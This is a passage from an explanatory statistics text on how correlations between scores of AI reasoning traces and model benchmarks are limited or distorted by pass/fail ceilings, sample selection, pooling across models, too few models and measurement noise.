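Many scores for reasoning have only two values. The answer is right or wrong, and the steps are all valid or they aren't. Statisticians call the correlation between two such scores phi. If a share p of traces have correct answers, a share q have valid steps, and a share b have both,

φ = (b − pq) / √(p(1 − p) q(1 − q))

The share with both cannot exceed the smaller of the two pass rates. If valid steps are the rarer, the largest possible b is q, and substituting it gives

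φ<sub>max</sub> = √( q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q)) )

With 90% correct answers and 50% valid traces, the maximum phi is √(0.05/0.45), or 0.33. Out of 100 traces, 90 have correct answers but only 50 are valid, so at least 40 invalid traces must have correct answers. *Effect Sizes for 2×2 Contingency Tables* derives the same kind of limit from the fact that no cell of the table can be negative. A phi of 0.30 would be close to the maximum here, even though it looks weak.

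The correlations calculated earlier from Zheng and colleagues' counts, 0.97 for grade-school problems and 0.56 for olympiad problems, are both exactly at this ceiling. Half the solutions in each set had correct answers, including every solution with valid steps. Solutions with valid steps made up 48% of the grade-school set but only 24% of the olympiad set. The olympiad correlation is lower only because more of the solutions with correct answers had faulty steps.

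A related limit applies when only one score is pass/fail. *Maximal point‐polyserial correlation for non‐normal random distributions* explains that fixing the distributions of two scores generally keeps their correlation from reaching 1. If legibility follows a bell curve and 90% of answers are correct, the correlation between legibility and correctness cannot exceed 0.58, even if every correct trace is more legible than every incorrect one.

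The tetrachoric correlation avoids the ceiling by estimating the correlation between two continuous hidden variables, one behind each pass/fail score. It assumes that these variables jointly follow a normal distribution and that a unit passes a test when its hidden value exceeds a threshold. The pass rates fix the thresholds, and the share of units that pass both tests then determines the correlation. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) applies this method to models' right and wrong answers on pairs of questions. If 48 of the 50 valid traces in the example had correct answers, phi would be 0.20 and the tetrachoric correlation about 0.44.

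The larger number depends on the assumption that a normal distribution generated the two outcomes. *Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) describes the measure as unnatural unless something close to this is true. The assumption is plausible for answer correctness, which may depend on whether a model's ability exceeds a question's difficulty, but less so for step validity, where a single error fails the whole trace. A single table of passes and fails can't test the assumption, because any table without an empty cell fits some normal distribution perfectly.

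When normality is doubtful, *smartcor* (2026) recommends Kendall's τ, which compares how two scores order each pair of units. This is reasonable for scores with several levels, but for two pass/fail scores the usual version of τ equals phi and so has the same ceiling. Reporting the counts for the four pass/fail combinations lets readers calculate whichever measure they prefer.

### What filters remove

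Studies of reasoning traces usually discard some of them. If a study keeps only correct answers, accuracy does not vary, so it cannot correlate with anything. Keeping only problems that every model solved selects for easier problems and probably narrows the range of trace quality too.

Filters can also create a correlation where none existed. Suppose step validity and legibility are unrelated, and a team has 400 traces, 100 of each combination. The team discards every trace that both has a faulty step and is hard to follow.

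| | Easy to follow | Hard to follow |
|---|---|---|
| All steps valid | 100 kept | 100 kept |
| Some step faulty | 100 kept | 100 discarded |

Phi is 0 among all 400 traces but −0.5 among the 300 that remain. All of the remaining hard-to-follow traces are valid, compared with half of the easy ones. The two properties seem to trade off because a trace that lacked one could stay in the sample only by having the other. This can happen whenever two properties both affect whether a study includes a unit, and statisticians call it Berkson's paradox.

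The false correlation can also be positive. Suppose a team studies step validity and faithfulness using only traces with correct answers. A faulty trace that determined the answer usually leads to a wrong one, so it drops out. Most of the faulty traces that remain are ones the model didn't use. If there were 100 traces of each combination, as before, and only the faulty, faithful ones dropped out, phi would be 0.5.

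Leaving out models whose developers hide their traces could have a similar effect. If developers were more willing to publish traces that were tidy, or that came from models too weak for competitors to want to copy, a strong model would enter the sample only when its traces were especially tidy. Accuracy and legibility would then correlate more positively among models with published traces than among all models. Nobody outside the companies can check whether this happens, because that would require the hidden traces.

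If the selection score is still available for the discarded units, a researcher can fill in the missing results. Suppose human experts check only the traces that a process reward model scored highly, and the team wants the correlation between the reward score and the experts' pass/fail verdicts. Pfaffel and colleagues would use the checked traces to estimate the chance of passing at each reward score, draw plausible verdicts for the unchecked traces from those estimates, and calculate the correlation in the completed data. They would repeat this many times and average the correlations. In their simulations with pass/fail outcomes, this method was more accurate than Thorndike's formulas. It assumes that the pattern among the high-scoring traces continues among the unchecked, low-scoring ones.

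### Saturated benchmarks

Progress in AI narrows ranges without anyone discarding data, because the best models' scores on a benchmark converge as they approach the maximum. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied this saturation in 60 text benchmarks. Their index compares the gap between the best score, s<sub>1</sub>, and the fifth-best, s<sub>5</sub>, with the uncertainty of that gap on a test of n questions:

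SE = √( (s<sub>1</sub>(1 − s<sub>1</sub>) + s<sub>5</sub>(1 − s<sub>5</sub>)) / √n )

index = exp( −((s<sub>1</sub> − s<sub>5</sub>) / SE)² )

The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty and near 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues found high saturation (0.7 or more) in 29 of the benchmarks, including 14 with very high saturation (0.9 or more).

The first formula uses √n where the ordinary standard error uses n, because Akhtar and colleagues wanted to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. On a 400-question test with scores of 95% and 93%, their formula gives an index of 0.93, which is very high saturation. Dividing by n gives 0.24, which they would class as low. Across the 60 benchmarks, the two versions produced similar rankings, with a Spearman correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category,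 so the count of 29 is much less secure than the ranking.

A high index also does not mean that models have mastered the task. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) applied the index to different kinds of benchmark. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had nearly perfect top scores. Most writing benchmarks were also highly saturated, but their top scores were well below the maximum. In both cases, a correlation across the top five models relies on small differences in accuracy, and much of that variation may be noise.

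Benchmarks can also saturate quickly. Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as a benchmark that had stayed unsaturated despite long exposure. By July 2026, ARC Prize, which runs it, had verified scores of 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 on the first version.

### Nine models on SpatialChain

Range, noise and selection are relevant to the main correlations in SpatialChain. Sousa and colleagues asked nine models 895 yes/no questions about photographs, such as whether there are kittens to the right of some bread that is to the right of a knife. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a reference trace for each question from a list of the objects in the picture and their positions, and the team kept only the traces that gave the correct answer. They scored the nine models' traces with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a trace shares with the reference. This is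 a crude measure of quality because a valid trace in different words scores badly, and Sousa and colleagues draw no conclusion about faithfulness from it.

They then correlated each model's accuracy with its average overlap score:

| Models | Number | r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | 0.69 | 0.05 to 0.93 |
| Without the two fine-tuned models | 7 | 0.45 | −0.46 to 0.90 |
| Qwen3-VL family only | 4 | 0.93 | −0.32 to 1.00 |

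The intervals come from Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). The limits are z plus and minus 1.96 standard errors, converted back to correlations. This calculation treats the nine models as independent, but two are retrained versions of two others, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

The correlation falls from 0.69 to 0.45 without the two models that Sousa and colleagues had fine-tuned (trained further) on SpatialChain. They write that the association "collapses", but a narrower range of overlap scores is enough to explain the drop. Those two models had overlap scores of about 0.65, while the other seven were between 0.30 and 0.44. Removing the two cuts the spread of overlap scores to 42% of its original value, and the Case 2 formula predicts that this alone would lower the correlation to 0.37, slightly below the observed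 0.45.

Fine-tuning is another possible explanation. It taught the two models to write like the reference traces and to answer this kind of question, so it could have raised both scores without better traces causing better answers. If so, the 0.69 is inflated and the seven-model figure is more informative.

The seven-model figure, however, depends on GPT-5.4, which had the lowest accuracy, 72.2%, and the lowest overlap score. Among the other six models, the correlation is −0.18. Their accuracies ranged from 78.4% to 81.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. The standard error of one model's accuracy on 895 questions is about 1.3 points, so most of the differences among the six could be due to chance. Comparisons are somewhat more precise than that standard error implies, because all the models answered the same questions, but six models with such similar scores can't establish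 a correlation in either direction.

Answers that can't be parsed also affect the correlation. An automatic check could not parse 25 answers from one of the seven models and 16 from another. When a judge model graded every answer instead, the accuracies of these two models were 1.8 and 1.4 points higher, and the seven-model correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.27.

The correlation of 0.93 for the Qwen3-VL family comes from two models, each measured before and after fine-tuning. Both original models are low on accuracy and overlap, and both fine-tuned models are high, so the four points amount to little more than two. Between the fine-tuned models, the more accurate one has slightly less overlap. The correlation also depends on the score used. When Sousa and colleagues had a judge mark how well each trace was grounded in the picture, the average mark correlated with accuracy at only 0.12 across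 all nine models.

With so few models, nobody can separate the effects of range, outliers and chance, because removing any model changes all three. Comparing traces within each model gives far more data. In seven of the nine models, traces with correct answers overlapped the reference significantly more than traces with wrong answers. The difference was about 0.067 for the two original Qwen models and between 0.03 and 0.04 after fine-tuning. Sousa and colleagues attribute the smaller difference to uniformly higher overlap in both groups. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was 0.007 and not significant. Its traces were about a third as long as the references, and Sousa and colleagues suggest that such short texts leave little room for quality to vary.

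## Theory: correlations across items, runs and models

Random error and a narrow range change the size of a correlation. A change of units can reverse its sign. The sociologist W. S. Robinson, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, gave the classic example in 1950, using the US census of 1930. Among the 97 million people aged ten or over, 9.9% of those born abroad were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of those born in the country. Across individuals, the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was 0.118. Robinson then took each of the 48 states as one data point and correlated its percentage of foreign-born residents with its percentage of illiterates. This time the correlation was −0.526. Across the Census Bureau's nine larger divisions it was −0.619. (Researchers later found that he had used the wrong state figures. The corrected value is about −0.46, so the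 sign stands.)

The signs differ because immigrants tended to settle in regions with above-average literacy (Friendly, Monette and Fox, 2013, *Elliptical Insights*). A state with many immigrants therefore tended to have a low illiteracy rate because of its native-born majority, even though immigrants were more often illiterate than native-born residents.

The same can happen with models in place of states and traces in place of people. Suppose each model's more legible traces are more often correct, but the companies with the most accurate models train them to reason in terse notes. Legibility and accuracy will then correlate positively within each model and negatively across the models' averages.

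### The ecological fallacy, its reverse and Simpson's paradox

Concluding from the averages alone that a model's clearer traces are less often correct is an example of the ecological fallacy. Hubert and Wainer, quoted in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (2011), trace the idea to a 1939 article by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike, which predates Robinson's paper, and add that group correlations tend to be much higher than individual ones. According to Wakefield's *Multi-level modelling, the ecologic fallacy, and hybrid study designs* (2009), the basic message of Robinson's paper is that one can estimate individual associations from group data only in very rare situations.

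Gnaldi, Tomaselli and Forcina (2015), in *Ecological fallacy and covariates*, show what goes wrong with an invented election at two polling stations:

| Station | Men's share of voters on the roll | Turnout | Turnout among men | Turnout among women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 70% | 75% | 69% |
| 2 | 60% | 40% | 50% | 25% |

Men voted at a higher rate than women at both stations, but the station with more men had the lower turnout, so the totals alone wrongly suggest that men vote less. If the stations are equally large, pooling everyone gives a turnout of 56% for men and 54% for women, a correlation of only 0.02 between being a man and voting. When the example is applied to models, a station corresponds to a model, a man to a faithful trace, and voting to a correct answer.

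Gnaldi and colleagues derive the condition under which a regression on group totals gives the right answer for individuals: the turnout rates of men and of women must be uncorrelated, across stations, with the share of men. Here both rates fall as that share rises, so the condition fails. The totals alone can't be used to check the condition, because fitting the regression makes its residuals uncorrelated with the shares whether or not the condition holds. A table of model averages has the same limitation, so conclusions about individual traces require scores for individual traces.

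The reverse mistake is to infer a relation among groups from one among individuals, which Friendly and colleagues call the atomistic fallacy. They imagine that richer people within each country die less often of heart disease. Richer countries could still have more heart disease if national wealth brings more fast food and larger portions. Likewise, even if each model's faithful traces are more accurate than its unfaithful ones, it doesn't follow that more accurate models are more faithful.

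Simpson's paradox is a pattern in data in which a relation over all units has the opposite direction from the relation within the groups. Charpentier (2025), in *When Numbers Mislead Us*, gives an invented example of two hospitals with 80 patients each. In hospital A, 60% of the seriously ill patients and 20% of the others die, while in hospital B, 70% and 30% die. Hospital A has a lower death rate for both kinds of patient, but its overall death rate is 50% and B's is 40%, because 60 of A's patients are seriously ill and only 20 of B's are.

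This reversal can't occur in accuracy when two models answer the same questions, since both have the same mix of hard and easy ones. But many reasoning scores use only some of the questions. Zaman and Srivastava's hint test keeps only the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. A strong model may change its answer mostly on hard questions, while a weak one often changes it on easy questions too. Their faithfulness scores would then come from different mixes of questions, and the model with the better overall score could be worse on both the hard and the easy ones.

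In Robinson's data, the correlation was positive both over all individuals and, on average, within states, so the data do not show Simpson's paradox. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) does show it when results from three language models are pooled. The paper tested whether a model that learns to find names in text in one African language will do it well in another if its internal representations of the two languages are similar. Across 132 language pairs, the Spearman correlations between similarity and success in the three models were 0.60, 0.37 and 0.51. Pooling all 396 points gave −0.18. The model with by far the highest average similarity (0.035, against 0.010 and 0.004) was also the least successful. The correlation across the three models' averages is −0.95, which made the pooled correlation negative.

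### Splitting a pooled correlation

A formula gives the proportions in which a pooled correlation mixes the relations between and within models. Write each trace's score as its model's average plus the trace's distance from that average. The distances add up to zero within each model, so products of an average and a distance cancel out. The covariance over all traces is then the covariance of the averages plus the covariance of the distances. Dividing by the standard deviations of the two scores gives

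r<sub>pooled</sub> = η<sub>X</sub> η<sub>Y</sub> r<sub>between</sub> + √((1 − η<sub>X</sub>²)(1 − η<sub>Y</sub>²)) r<sub>within</sub>

The symbols are:

- r<sub>pooled</sub>, the pooled correlation over all traces;
- η<sub>X</sub>² and η<sub>Y</sub>² (eta squared), the share of each score's variance that lies between models, which is the variance of the model averages divided by the variance over all traces;
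- r<sub>between</sub>, the correlation across model averages, where each model counts in proportion to its number of traces;
- r<sub>within</sub>, the correlation between the traces' distances from their own models' averages.

This is Robinson's equation, rearranged. Suppose 30% of the variance of both scores lies between models, r<sub>between</sub> is −0.6 and r<sub>within</sub> is 0.3. Then

r<sub>pooled</sub> = 0.3 × (−0.6) + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.03

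A study that pooled traces from different models would report that the two properties are unrelated, although their correlation is fairly strong and negative between models, and moderate and positive within them. Collecting more traces or reducing the noise in the judge would not reveal the mistake, but computing the two correlations separately would. This only requires labeling each trace with the model that wrote it.

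The pooled correlation can also be weaker than both the between-model and within-model correlations. Suppose 80% of the variance of one score lies between models, but only 5% of the variance of the other does. The between-model correlation then has a weight of 0.20 and the within-model correlation a weight of 0.44, which add up to 0.64, not 1. If both correlations are 0.5, the pooled correlation is 0.32. By contrast, Friendly and colleagues show that the regression slope over all units always lies between the slope within groups and the slope between them.

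The formula also shows an error in Robinson's paper. He argued that group correlations usually exceed individual ones because the correlation inside an area is "certainly not larger" than the correlation in the whole population. But in his own immigration data, the correlation is 0.118 in the whole population and negative between states, which is possible only if the correlation within states is larger than 0.118. If 4% of the variance of each variable lay between states, for instance, the correlation within states would be about 0.14. Some later writers, including Friendly and colleagues, present the whole-population figure of 0.118 as the correlation within states.

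*Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) measures the share of variance that lies between groups, with languages as the groups. It compares statistics that might predict how hard a model finds questions about whether one sentence follows from another in various African languages. One statistic, with 76% of its variance between languages, had a pooled correlation of 0.296 with the target, a change in probability. Controlling for language cut this to 0.061. Another statistic had only 4% of its variance between languages, and its correlation went from −0.009 to −0.127 with the same control. Anyone choosing between the two by pooled correlation would have picked the one that predicts less well within a language. The second case also shows that a small share can matter, because the weight on r<sub>between</sub> contains η, the square root of the share, which is 0.2 here.

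### What averaging does to a correlation

Averages often correlate more strongly than single traces simply because they are less noisy. Suppose two scores have a correlation of 0.8 across models' long-run averages, but a single trace measures its model's average on each score with a reliability of only 0.1. If a study scores one trace per model, and the two scores' deviations from those averages are uncorrelated, it will find a correlation of 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. Averaging 100 traces from each of the same models raises the reliability to 0.92, by the Spearman–Brown formula, and the correlation to 0.73.

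This reliability is η² under another name, since both are the share of the variance that lies between models. Everything that distinguishes one trace from another by the same model counts as noise here, including real differences in quality. If those differences are themselves correlated, and both scores come from the same traces, the earlier formula for correlated errors applies, and the correlation between averages of k traces is

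r<sub>k</sub> = R<sub>k</sub> r<sub>between</sub> + (1 − R<sub>k</sub>) r<sub>within</sub>

where R<sub>k</sub> is the reliability of the average, assumed equal for the two scores. With R<sub>1</sub> = 0.1 and r<sub>between</sub> = 0.8, this gives:

| Traces averaged per model | If r<sub>within</sub> = 0 | If r<sub>within</sub> = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | −0.37 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

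In the last column, averaging removes noise, but it also shifts the correlation from mostly reflecting differences between individual traces, with one trace per model, to mostly reflecting differences between models, with 100. These differences can have quite different causes. A model may write one clear trace and one confused one because the second question was harder or because it took a wrong turn early on. Two models may differ in clarity because only one company rewarded readable working during training. A high correlation between averages therefore does not prove that the relation was present among traces and hidden by noise.

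Agreement between judges shows the noise effect more cleanly, because the judges are meant to score the same thing. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), three judge models scored the output of 32 language models on 100 prompts. The judges' rankings of the models by average score had a mean correlation of 0.99, but their scores for single outputs correlated at only 0.72. The paper calls this gap a "Resolution Paradox" and attributes much of the disagreement on single outputs to an illusion in the judges' evaluations.

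Averaging could explain why the judges' marks correlate more strongly across models than within one. Suppose marks within a model have a variance of 1, of which two judges share 0.72 and each has 0.28 of its own, so their marks correlate at 0.72. Averaging 100 marks reduces these variances to 0.0072 and 0.0028. If the models' true averages have a variance of 0.25, the judges' averages will correlate at 0.2572 / 0.26, or 0.99. This high correlation doesn't prove that the judges are sound, since all three could share a bias, such as a preference for long traces.

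The method of averaging can matter too. Suppose one trace has two steps, both valid, and another has 18, of which nine are valid. The average share of valid steps per trace is 75%, but the share over all 20 steps is 55%. A model that writes long traces on hard questions will look better by the first calculation than by the second. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows that accuracy doesn't have this problem, since every answer counts once. But it proves that the Dice coefficient, a score that combines false alarms and misses, becomes close to plain accuracy if researchers compute it for each example and then average. Two studies that report "average" step validity may therefore have calculated different scores.

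### Confounders at each level

A confounder is a third variable that affects both scores and so makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. The level of analysis determines which variables can be confounders, because a variable that is constant across the units cannot make their scores differ.

Within one model, item difficulty is the most likely confounder. A hard question makes a right answer less likely and the working longer and messier. Accuracy and legibility will then correlate across items even if, among repeated attempts at one question, the messy attempts are right as often as the tidy ones. The subject of the question can have a similar effect. Lanham and colleagues found that answers with and without the reasoning trace differed far more often on algebra problems than on school science questions. In a test set that mixes the two, any difference in accuracy between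 the subjects would appear as a correlation between accuracy and faithfulness.

Comparing several attempts at the same question removes both confounders. The researcher subtracts each question's average from the scores for that question and correlates what remains. However, questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong then contribute nothing, so the result describes only questions of middling difficulty for that model.

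If every model answers every question, item difficulty does not confound correlations between models, but model size, model family (models from one developer that share a design or training data) and training recipe do. In another of Charpentier's examples, countries where people smoke more have longer life expectancy because they also tend to be richer and have better hospitals, although smoking shortens each smoker's life. Similarly, a large model trained on a great deal of data may score well on both accuracy and step validity because of its size, and changing one score need not change the other.

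Researchers can try to adjust for such variables. Roytburg and colleagues found a correlation of −0.28 between reward models' scores for traces and how much those traces helped weaker models. It shrank to −0.08 when they controlled for accuracy, and they concluded that the scores reflect legibility only through correctness. The adjustment makes sense, but for a claim about models the sample size is twelve, and neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. Usefulness also had a correlation of 0.68 with trace length, so length is another variable to consider. Adjusting for length, size, family and recipe together would use up most of the information in twelve data points.

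Computing correlations within each model controls for size, family and recipe, including details of the recipe that the developer has kept secret, because none of these varies within a model. It does not control for item difficulty. If all models answered the same items, a researcher can remove constant differences between models and between items by subtracting the model's average and the item's average from each score, then adding back the overall average.

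Checkpoints of a single training run share a size, a family and a recipe, but they also share a time trend, so nearly any two scores that improve with training will correlate across them. Suppose two scores each rise steadily over a run by six times the standard deviation of their random fluctuations, and the fluctuations in one are unrelated to those in the other. In units where the fluctuations have a variance of 1, the steady rise has a variance of 6²/12, or 3. The correlation across many evenly spaced checkpoints is therefore 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75.

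Correlating the changes from one checkpoint to the next removes a steady trend, and in this example the correlation would fall to about zero. A correlation that remains is better evidence of a connection, though a common cause such as a change in the learning rate could still move both scores at the same checkpoint. Differences between neighbouring checkpoints are noisier than the scores, so a weak correlation between changes may just be due to attenuation.

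### Twelve models are twelve data points

Suppose a team collects 1,000 traces from each of twelve models to find out whether more accurate models are more faithful. The question is about differences between models, so the sample size is twelve even though the team has 12,000 traces. More traces per model make each model's average more precise, but they do not address the risk that these twelve models happen to show a pattern that another twelve would not.

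Using the number of traces as the sample size for such a claim is false replication, also known as pseudoreplication. *Grounding the data*, a comment on psychological research that used average scores for US states, similarly argues that because states are the only unit in the sample, inferences can only be about states.

The error can be large. Suppose two scores are uncorrelated, both within models and across the whole population of models, and 30% of the variance of each lies between models. In a random sample of twelve models, r<sub>between</sub> will vary around zero by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.30. This adds about 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.09, to the typical error of the pooled correlation. The usual formula for 12,000 independent traces gives a standard error of only 0.009. A team that relied on this formula would find a statistically significant correlation more than 80%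 of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

A valid test treats the twelve averages as twelve data points. The correlation must then be above 0.58 or below −0.58 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. Roytburg and colleagues reported a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and usefulness, which has a 95% interval of roughly −0.79 to 0.24. Their three datasets don't change this, because the same twelve models appear in each.

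Even twelve may be too generous. Models from one family tend to have similar scores, so a second member adds less information than an unrelated model would. If the models come in families of m, and the correlation between members of a family is ρ<sub>X</sub> on one score and ρ<sub>Y</sub> on the other, the effective number of models for testing whether the two scores are related is approximately

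n / (1 + (m − 1) ρ<sub>X</sub> ρ<sub>Y</sub>)

With twelve models in four families of three, and a resemblance of 0.8 on both scores, the formula gives 12 / 2.28, or the equivalent of about five unrelated models. A correlation across five unrelated models has to exceed 0.88 to pass the 5% test. The formula is rough with so few models, and nobody knows the resemblances precisely, but it shows why a new developer's model adds more information to such a study than another version of one already in it. Fine-tuned copies and models trained on another model's output raise the same problem, even under different brand names.

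For a within-model claim, by contrast, the 12,000 traces can establish a relation very precisely for these twelve models. Whether it extends to other models depends on how much the twelve within-model correlations differ from each other, and the sample size for that is again twelve. Several traces for the same question are also not independent, so 1,000 traces from 50 questions are equivalent to between 50 and 1,000 independent data points, depending on how similar the attempts at each question are.

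### When averages are the right unit

Robinson concluded that group correlations could not replace individual ones and hoped to prevent the "future computation of meaningless correlations". Many scientists took this as a reason to distrust group data altogether. A Harvard Medical School news report on a later study of the same census calls this an overinterpretation. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* criticises the resulting belief that individual-level associations are inherently more truthful.

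The later study, *Revisiting Robinson* (Subramanian, Jones and colleagues, 2009), fitted statistical models in which the chance of being illiterate depended on both the person and the state. The states' mix of race and nativity could not explain the large differences in illiteracy between them, and laws that segregated schools had a strong effect, especially on Black residents. Allowing for differences between states considerably weakened the associations between illiteracy and race or nativity among individuals, so part of those associations reflected where people lived. Similarly, when traces from several models are pooled, much of a correlation "at the level of traces" may come from differences between the models.

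Averages are also exactly what some decisions require. A company choosing between two models will get all of the chosen model's traces, good and bad, so it needs to know how the models' averages relate. If two scores follow a joint normal distribution across models, the chance that the better of two random models on one score is also better on the other is

1/2 + arcsin(r<sub>between</sub>) / π

with the arcsine in radians. At the 0.8 of the earlier example, the chance is 80%. Someone who put the 0.08 found with single traces into the formula would get 53%, and might wrongly decide that the first score was useless for choosing a model. With the −0.39 that Roytburg and colleagues found, the more accurate of two models would write the more useful traces only 37% of the time, although the interval for twelve models allows anything from 21% to 58%.

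Confounding matters less to a buyer choosing a model. If large models are both more accurate and more faithful, accuracy helps the buyer find a faithful model even if the two aren't directly related. The correlation only has to hold among the models on offer, though a new training method could break it. A developer who hopes to make a model more faithful by training it for accuracy needs evidence of cause and effect, which a correlation across existing models can't provide.

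A user who samples ten traces from one model and wants to keep the best needs yet another correlation, the one across attempts by the same model at the same question, because both the model and the question are fixed. Mixed-effects regression, which has a separate term for each level, can estimate this correlation and the between-model one from the same data, provided they include several attempts per question and enough models.

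## Repeated measurement: how reproducible the scores are

The earlier formulas mostly use invented reliabilities. Researchers have repeated measurements for versions of all four scores, but many of the reported figures are not reliabilities. An agreement rate is the share of cases in which two measurements match, and it can be high simply because nearly every case gets the same mark. A correlation between two rankings of models is closer to a reliability, provided the two measurements are interchangeable. Each figure also applies only to the units it was calculated on.

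### Accuracy with a new prompt or a new sample

Checking the same answer against the same key always gives the same result, so accuracy changes on repetition only if the model's answers change, as they can when the prompt is different. Li and Ni tested 15 open models with at most 7 billion parameters on the 2,365 questions of ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. Each model answered every question in 32 configurations, combining four wordings of the instructions, four orders of the options, and either no worked examples or two.

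The limit of 0.65 mentioned earlier comes from this experiment. It is a true reliability, measured across questions within one model, and it describes how well a single configuration shows which questions are hard for that model. Three of the 15 models reached it. Reliability was 0.36 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 0.15 for Llama-3.2-1B, and 0.04 for two tiny models that were mostly guessing. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a model at 0.65 needs five configurations to reach 0.90, and a model at 0.36 needs 16. Even at 0.65, a correlation between question difficulty and a perfectly measured property would shrink by about a fifth.

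These models wrote no traces, and the same prompt always produced the same answer. A model that writes a trace usually samples it at random, so it can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next.

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, measured how much sampling changes which of 1,023 competition mathematics problems count as hard for a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They called a problem hard if the model solved it in at most 10% of attempts. In two batches of 32 attempts from the same checkpoint, 80% of the problems that were hard in either batch were hard in both. Between models trained with different seeds, the overlap was 75%. Most of the disagreement between seeds was therefore sampling noise.

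The overlap measures how often the labels match, and it depends on how many problems lie near the cutoff. A problem with a true success rate of exactly 10% will count as hard in about 60% of batches of 32, so two batches will give it the same label only about half the time. The success rates may be more reproducible than the labels. With 8 to 16 attempts per problem, the overlap was between 63% and 73%. Chakma and colleagues project that an overlap of 90% would take 242 attempts.

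More repeats can make the labels worse if the researcher combines them badly. From the same 292 candidate problems, using a single training run left between 145 and 150 classed as hard but solvable, depending on the run. A published rule that drops a problem if any of five runs never solved it in training left 74, while dropping a problem only if all five runs never solved it left 228. Pooling all the attempts into one success rate avoids this, because the estimate gets closer to the true rate as the number of attempts grows.

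### Rankings of models under different prompts

Averaging over 2,365 questions removes most of the noise in single questions, but a change of prompt can help or hurt a model on many questions at once. In Li and Ni's data, Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt had no worked examples and lost by 16.6 points when it had two. They compared 270 pairs of models across four benchmarks. The same model was clearly ahead in both settings in 221 pairs, the order reversed in 16, and the other 33 were too close to call in at least one setting.

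These counts are not a reliability coefficient, and the 16 reversals reflect one model more than rankings in general, since Llama-3.2-3B took part in 15 of them. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 88.5% to 67.7% when Li and Ni wrote the two examples directly above each question, but was about 89% when they supplied the same examples as earlier turns of a conversation. Averaging the two settings would have hidden the problem, because one model was clearly ahead on average in 15 of the 16 reversed pairs.

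Li and Ni also compared each model with itself by splitting its prompts at random into two halves and testing whether accuracy differed between them. When they tested the average of the two settings, with a margin of error that allowed only for the choice of questions, the model came out better than itself in 18.7% of splits. Requiring a clear lead in both settings reduced this to 3.6%. The usual standard error of an accuracy also allows only for the choice of questions, so it is too small for a claim about prompts in general.

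### Accuracy with a new checkpoint or training run

Training also adds variation. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) evaluated the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model on ARC Challenge, the harder companion to ARC-Easy. The highest and lowest accuracies differed by 1.7 percentage points, although the model was nearly finished. They also trained 20 models of this size, ten with different random starting values and ten with the training data in different orders. Benchmarks with more variation between late checkpoints also had more variation between these runs (R² of 0.82 for starting values and 0.86 for data order). A developer can therefore roughly estimate a benchmark's noise from a single training run.

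To judge whether this noise matters, Heineman and colleagues divided the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models by the standard deviation of scores across late checkpoints. They expressed both relative to average scores. For billion-parameter models trained on 25 different collections of text, this signal-to-noise ratio was 27.9 on TriviaQA (general knowledge), 9.8 on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), 6.6 on ARC Challenge, 1.9 on a set of competition mathematics problems and 1.2 on GSM8K.

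The ratio can be roughly converted into a reliability. If 25 models differed only by normally distributed noise, the gap between the best and the worst would average about 3.9 standard deviations. The ratios for the two mathematics benchmarks are below that, so they are no evidence that the models differ. For a ratio s above 3.9, the reliability across models is roughly 1 − (3.9/s)², which gives 0.65 for ARC Challenge and 0.84 for MMLU. This estimate counts only the variation between checkpoints as noise.

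The results in mathematics are poor because the models are weak and solve too few problems for accuracy to separate them. When Heineman and colleagues instead measured how much probability each model assigned to the correct solution, the ratio on the competition problems rose from 1.9 to 88.6. That is a different score, however, and a stronger group of models could have a much higher ratio with accuracy.

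Reproducibility also depends on whether a second training run would raise success rates on the same problems. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, collected 18 models that various groups had trained from one of two small base models, mostly with reinforcement learning. Each model attempted every problem 64 times. The score was the model's gain in success rate over its base model, on problems that the base model solved in at most about 10% of attempts.

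Duan reports a "noise ceiling" of 0.89 for one base model and 0.90 for the other. A noise ceiling is the square root of a reliability, so the reliabilities are 0.79 and 0.81. These are reliabilities across problems for the gain averaged over five independent runs of the first base model and eight of the second. The gain from a single run is much less reproducible. Only 28% of its variance is shared with other runs for the first base model, and 36% for the second. Sampling noise accounts for another 5% and 7%, and the rest is specific to the run. A list of the problems that improved in one team's run would therefore only partly match the list from another team's run.

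The shared part may also be somewhat smaller than the ceilings suggest. Every gain subtracts the same estimate of the base model's success rate, so if that estimate is too low for a problem, all the runs appear to improve on that problem. This is the correlated error that inflates correlations in the attenuation formula. The ceilings fell to 0.80 and 0.84 when the two sides of each comparison used separate estimates. The agreement does not carry over to a new base model. On 152 problems that both base models sometimes solved, their average gains correlated at only 0.25.

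### Rubric marks and the meaning of "within one point"

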